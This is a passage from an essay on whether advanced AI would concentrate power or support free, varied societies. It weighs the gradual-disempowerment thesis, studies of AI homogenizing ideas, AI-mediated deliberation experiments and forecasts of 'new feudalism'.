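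The case depends on a forecast that AI will outdo people at nearly every kind of mental work. Kulveit and colleagues support it with historical comparisons and an analysis of incentives. They also propose ways to measure whether the process has begun, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

### Owners, rivals and strikers

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes published online, accepts that wages may disappear but denies that everyone would lose power. The machines' human owners would receive the income, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned for themselves. The notes therefore predict that power would be concentrated in a few people, as long as AI systems do what people intend. Their author guesses that either this concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems that don't do what people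 intend is about ten times as likely as a world in which well-behaved AI leaves everyone powerless.

That is a good objection to the claim about all of humanity, but it does little to help Turchin's argument. A few dozen owners and officials who needed nobody else's work or ideas could ignore other people's freedom more easily than any Soviet leader could. Formal ownership is also not always the same as control. British monarchs still have to approve every law, but none has refused since 1708. However, they lost the power to refuse partly through a civil war and a revolution, so the loss did not go unnoticed.

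*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, makes a different objection. With or without AI, an individual has almost no bargaining power if the rest of society unites against him, but this seldom happens because people rarely collude. According to the post, there is no reason for AI systems in China and America to collude either, so checks and balances should last. The mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe, however, does not require collusion, because competition drives it. The Soviet Union is also a counterexample to the general point, because the state owned every employer and a dismissed physicist did find them all united against him.

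Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such scenarios leave out resistance. He notes that the feedback loops in *Gradual Disempowerment* only make matters worse, whereas real societies also react against changes they dislike. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He imagines a possible conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and movements of people it has harmed. He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds because their laws and institutions differ, which would preserve some of the alternatives that Turchin wanted.

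People who expect a conflict may start one before the technology arrives, a kind of break Jedlička calls a "social singularity". His historical examples are less encouraging. The machine-breakers had little lasting success. Hollywood writers won rules on the use of AI by striking in 2023, but the studios still needed their scripts. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so this form of resistance is strongest early and would weaken as the process Kulveit and colleagues describe continued.

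### Do shared models make ideas more alike?

Turchin's theory requires variety as well as quality, and people who all consult similar machines may produce less variety. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested this in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024). They asked 293 people to write very short stories, either alone, with the option of requesting one idea from GPT-4, or with the option of requesting up to five. Readers rated stories from the five-idea group about 8 per cent more novel than stories by people who worked alone, and the least creative writers gained most. But the stories by writers with access to AI were about 10 per cent more similar to one another.

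Each writer gained by using AI, but the collection as a whole became less varied. To see why that could matter, suppose ten researchers work on a problem, each with an independent idea that has a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. An AI system then offers all of them the same idea, which has a 30 per cent chance. Every researcher who accepts it triples his own chance, but if all ten accept, the chance that anyone solves the problem falls to 30 per cent.

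The machines may also resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked more than 70 language models 100 real questions with no single right answer, and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. They used software to compare the answers' meanings, with a similarity score close to 1 indicating nearly the same meaning. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to one question had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, and two models from one company produced the same motto word for word.

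Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated part of the study with 15 newer models and reanalysed some of the original data. The two teams disagree on several points:

| Question | Jiang and colleagues | Schaeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What do models compare time to? | Mostly a river or a weaver | A river in 80.5% of answers, then a sculptor, a pickpocket, a weaver and many others |
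| Does a similarity above 0.8 mean the ideas are the same? | It is a sign of repetition | Not always, since 20–32% of pairs with different ideas also exceed it |
| What would help? | Changes in training as well as in how people use models | A different prompt already increases variety |

Some of the effect remains, since the original pairs of answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But neither team compared the models with people answering the same questions, so nobody knows whether the models are less varied than a crowd of human writers. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not establish the hivemind, but they do not claim to have refuted it.

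Turchin would have cared most about the rare answers, because he thought that a few unusual associations turn out to be useful, though most lead nowhere. The models did give rare answers, but largely because five of the 15 models often listed several metaphors. Of the answers with a single metaphor, 85 per cent used the river. If ten people each took one of these answers at random, the chance that all ten got the river would be about one in five.

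Free people may still be valuable as independent sources of ideas, even if a machine outperforms each of them. But this practical argument is limited, because a government could try to get independent sources by training several very different machines.

### AI as a mediator

The same technology might also help people to integrate freely. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and selected one through a simulated vote. The members then criticized the chosen statement, and the system revised it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56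 per cent of the time, and the groups became less divided.

Turchin's v-groups had to reach consensus face to face, which could silence anyone afraid of a quarrel. With the AI, people wrote their objections privately, and the revised statements gave minority criticism more weight than the critics' share of the group. But participants only modestly preferred the AI, and the statements were not binding. Whoever controls such a system could also bias its drafts without the participants noticing.

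In a later trial, between April and July 2024, Andrew Konya, Luke Thorburn and colleagues brought together about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (2025) reports that the participants produced joint statements with at least 84 per cent support on each side. They had already chosen to work for peace, so the result is weak evidence of how other Israelis and Palestinians would respond.

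Plurality, a programme that grew out of work by the economist Glen Weyl and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, aims to build whole institutions around technology of this kind. Plurality's *Living in a ⿻ World* describes people as members of many groups that overlap without forming a hierarchy. For example, about 6 per cent of Catholics live in the United States, and about 23 per cent of Americans are Catholic, so neither group contains the other. The text opposes both a society of isolated individuals and a single AI planning system that treats social differences as an obstacle. A society of overlapping groups has no single top for anyone to capture, unlike Turchin's plan, which placed every group under a higher one.

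Plurality cites research finding that independent scientific teams with different methods tend to produce more reliable knowledge than closely connected teams that keep working together. This supports Turchin's case for variety better than any comparison with cells. But Plurality also reports that computer models simulating such diversity have made discoveries beyond those of ordinary human science. If so, machines may be able to replace even the variety that free people provide.

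Deliberation also cannot solve the problem Kulveit and colleagues raise. It helps people agree on what to ask for, but a government that no longer depends on them can ignore what they ask.

### "New feudalism" and the "World-Organism"

Grinin, Grinin and Malkov (2023), in *Sociopolitical Transformations*, describe two extreme futures that resemble Turchin's alternatives, but expect neither in its pure form. The first, "new feudalism", is essentially a totalitarian system rebuilt with modern technology. In the second, the "World-Organism", people have highly specialized occupations but face no discrimination, and they use computer networks to coordinate their actions and govern themselves by direct democracy.

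The three scholars prefer the second future because it depends on cooperation instead of competition, and they want it to preserve people's privacy, individuality and initiative. Turchin would have recognized both the organism and the emphasis on initiative. They also think an effective transition would need a universal ideology able to overcome conflicts between faiths, nations and civilizations. Turchin's socialism has the same difficulty, since a shared ideology is compatible with initiative only if people may reject it. Deep specialization would also make it harder for people to leave.

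Both futures could use the same technology. Harper (2026), in *The Cybernetic Revolution*, reviews a 2024 book in which Leonid Grinin, Anton Grinin and Andrey Korotayev forecast this technology in detail. They expect "self-managing systems", which run complex processes with little or no human intervention, to begin replacing human administrators in the mid-2030s. In government, these systems would produce an "e-state" that costs less to run but controls people more closely. They expect frustration, alienation and possibly serious conflict as a result.

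Harper warns, much as Turchin did, that a society that only selects among what it already has will reach a dead end. He thinks designers will therefore have to build in ways of generating variety. Machines might supply that variety as well as people could, and in the new feudalism they might supply it only to the rulers.
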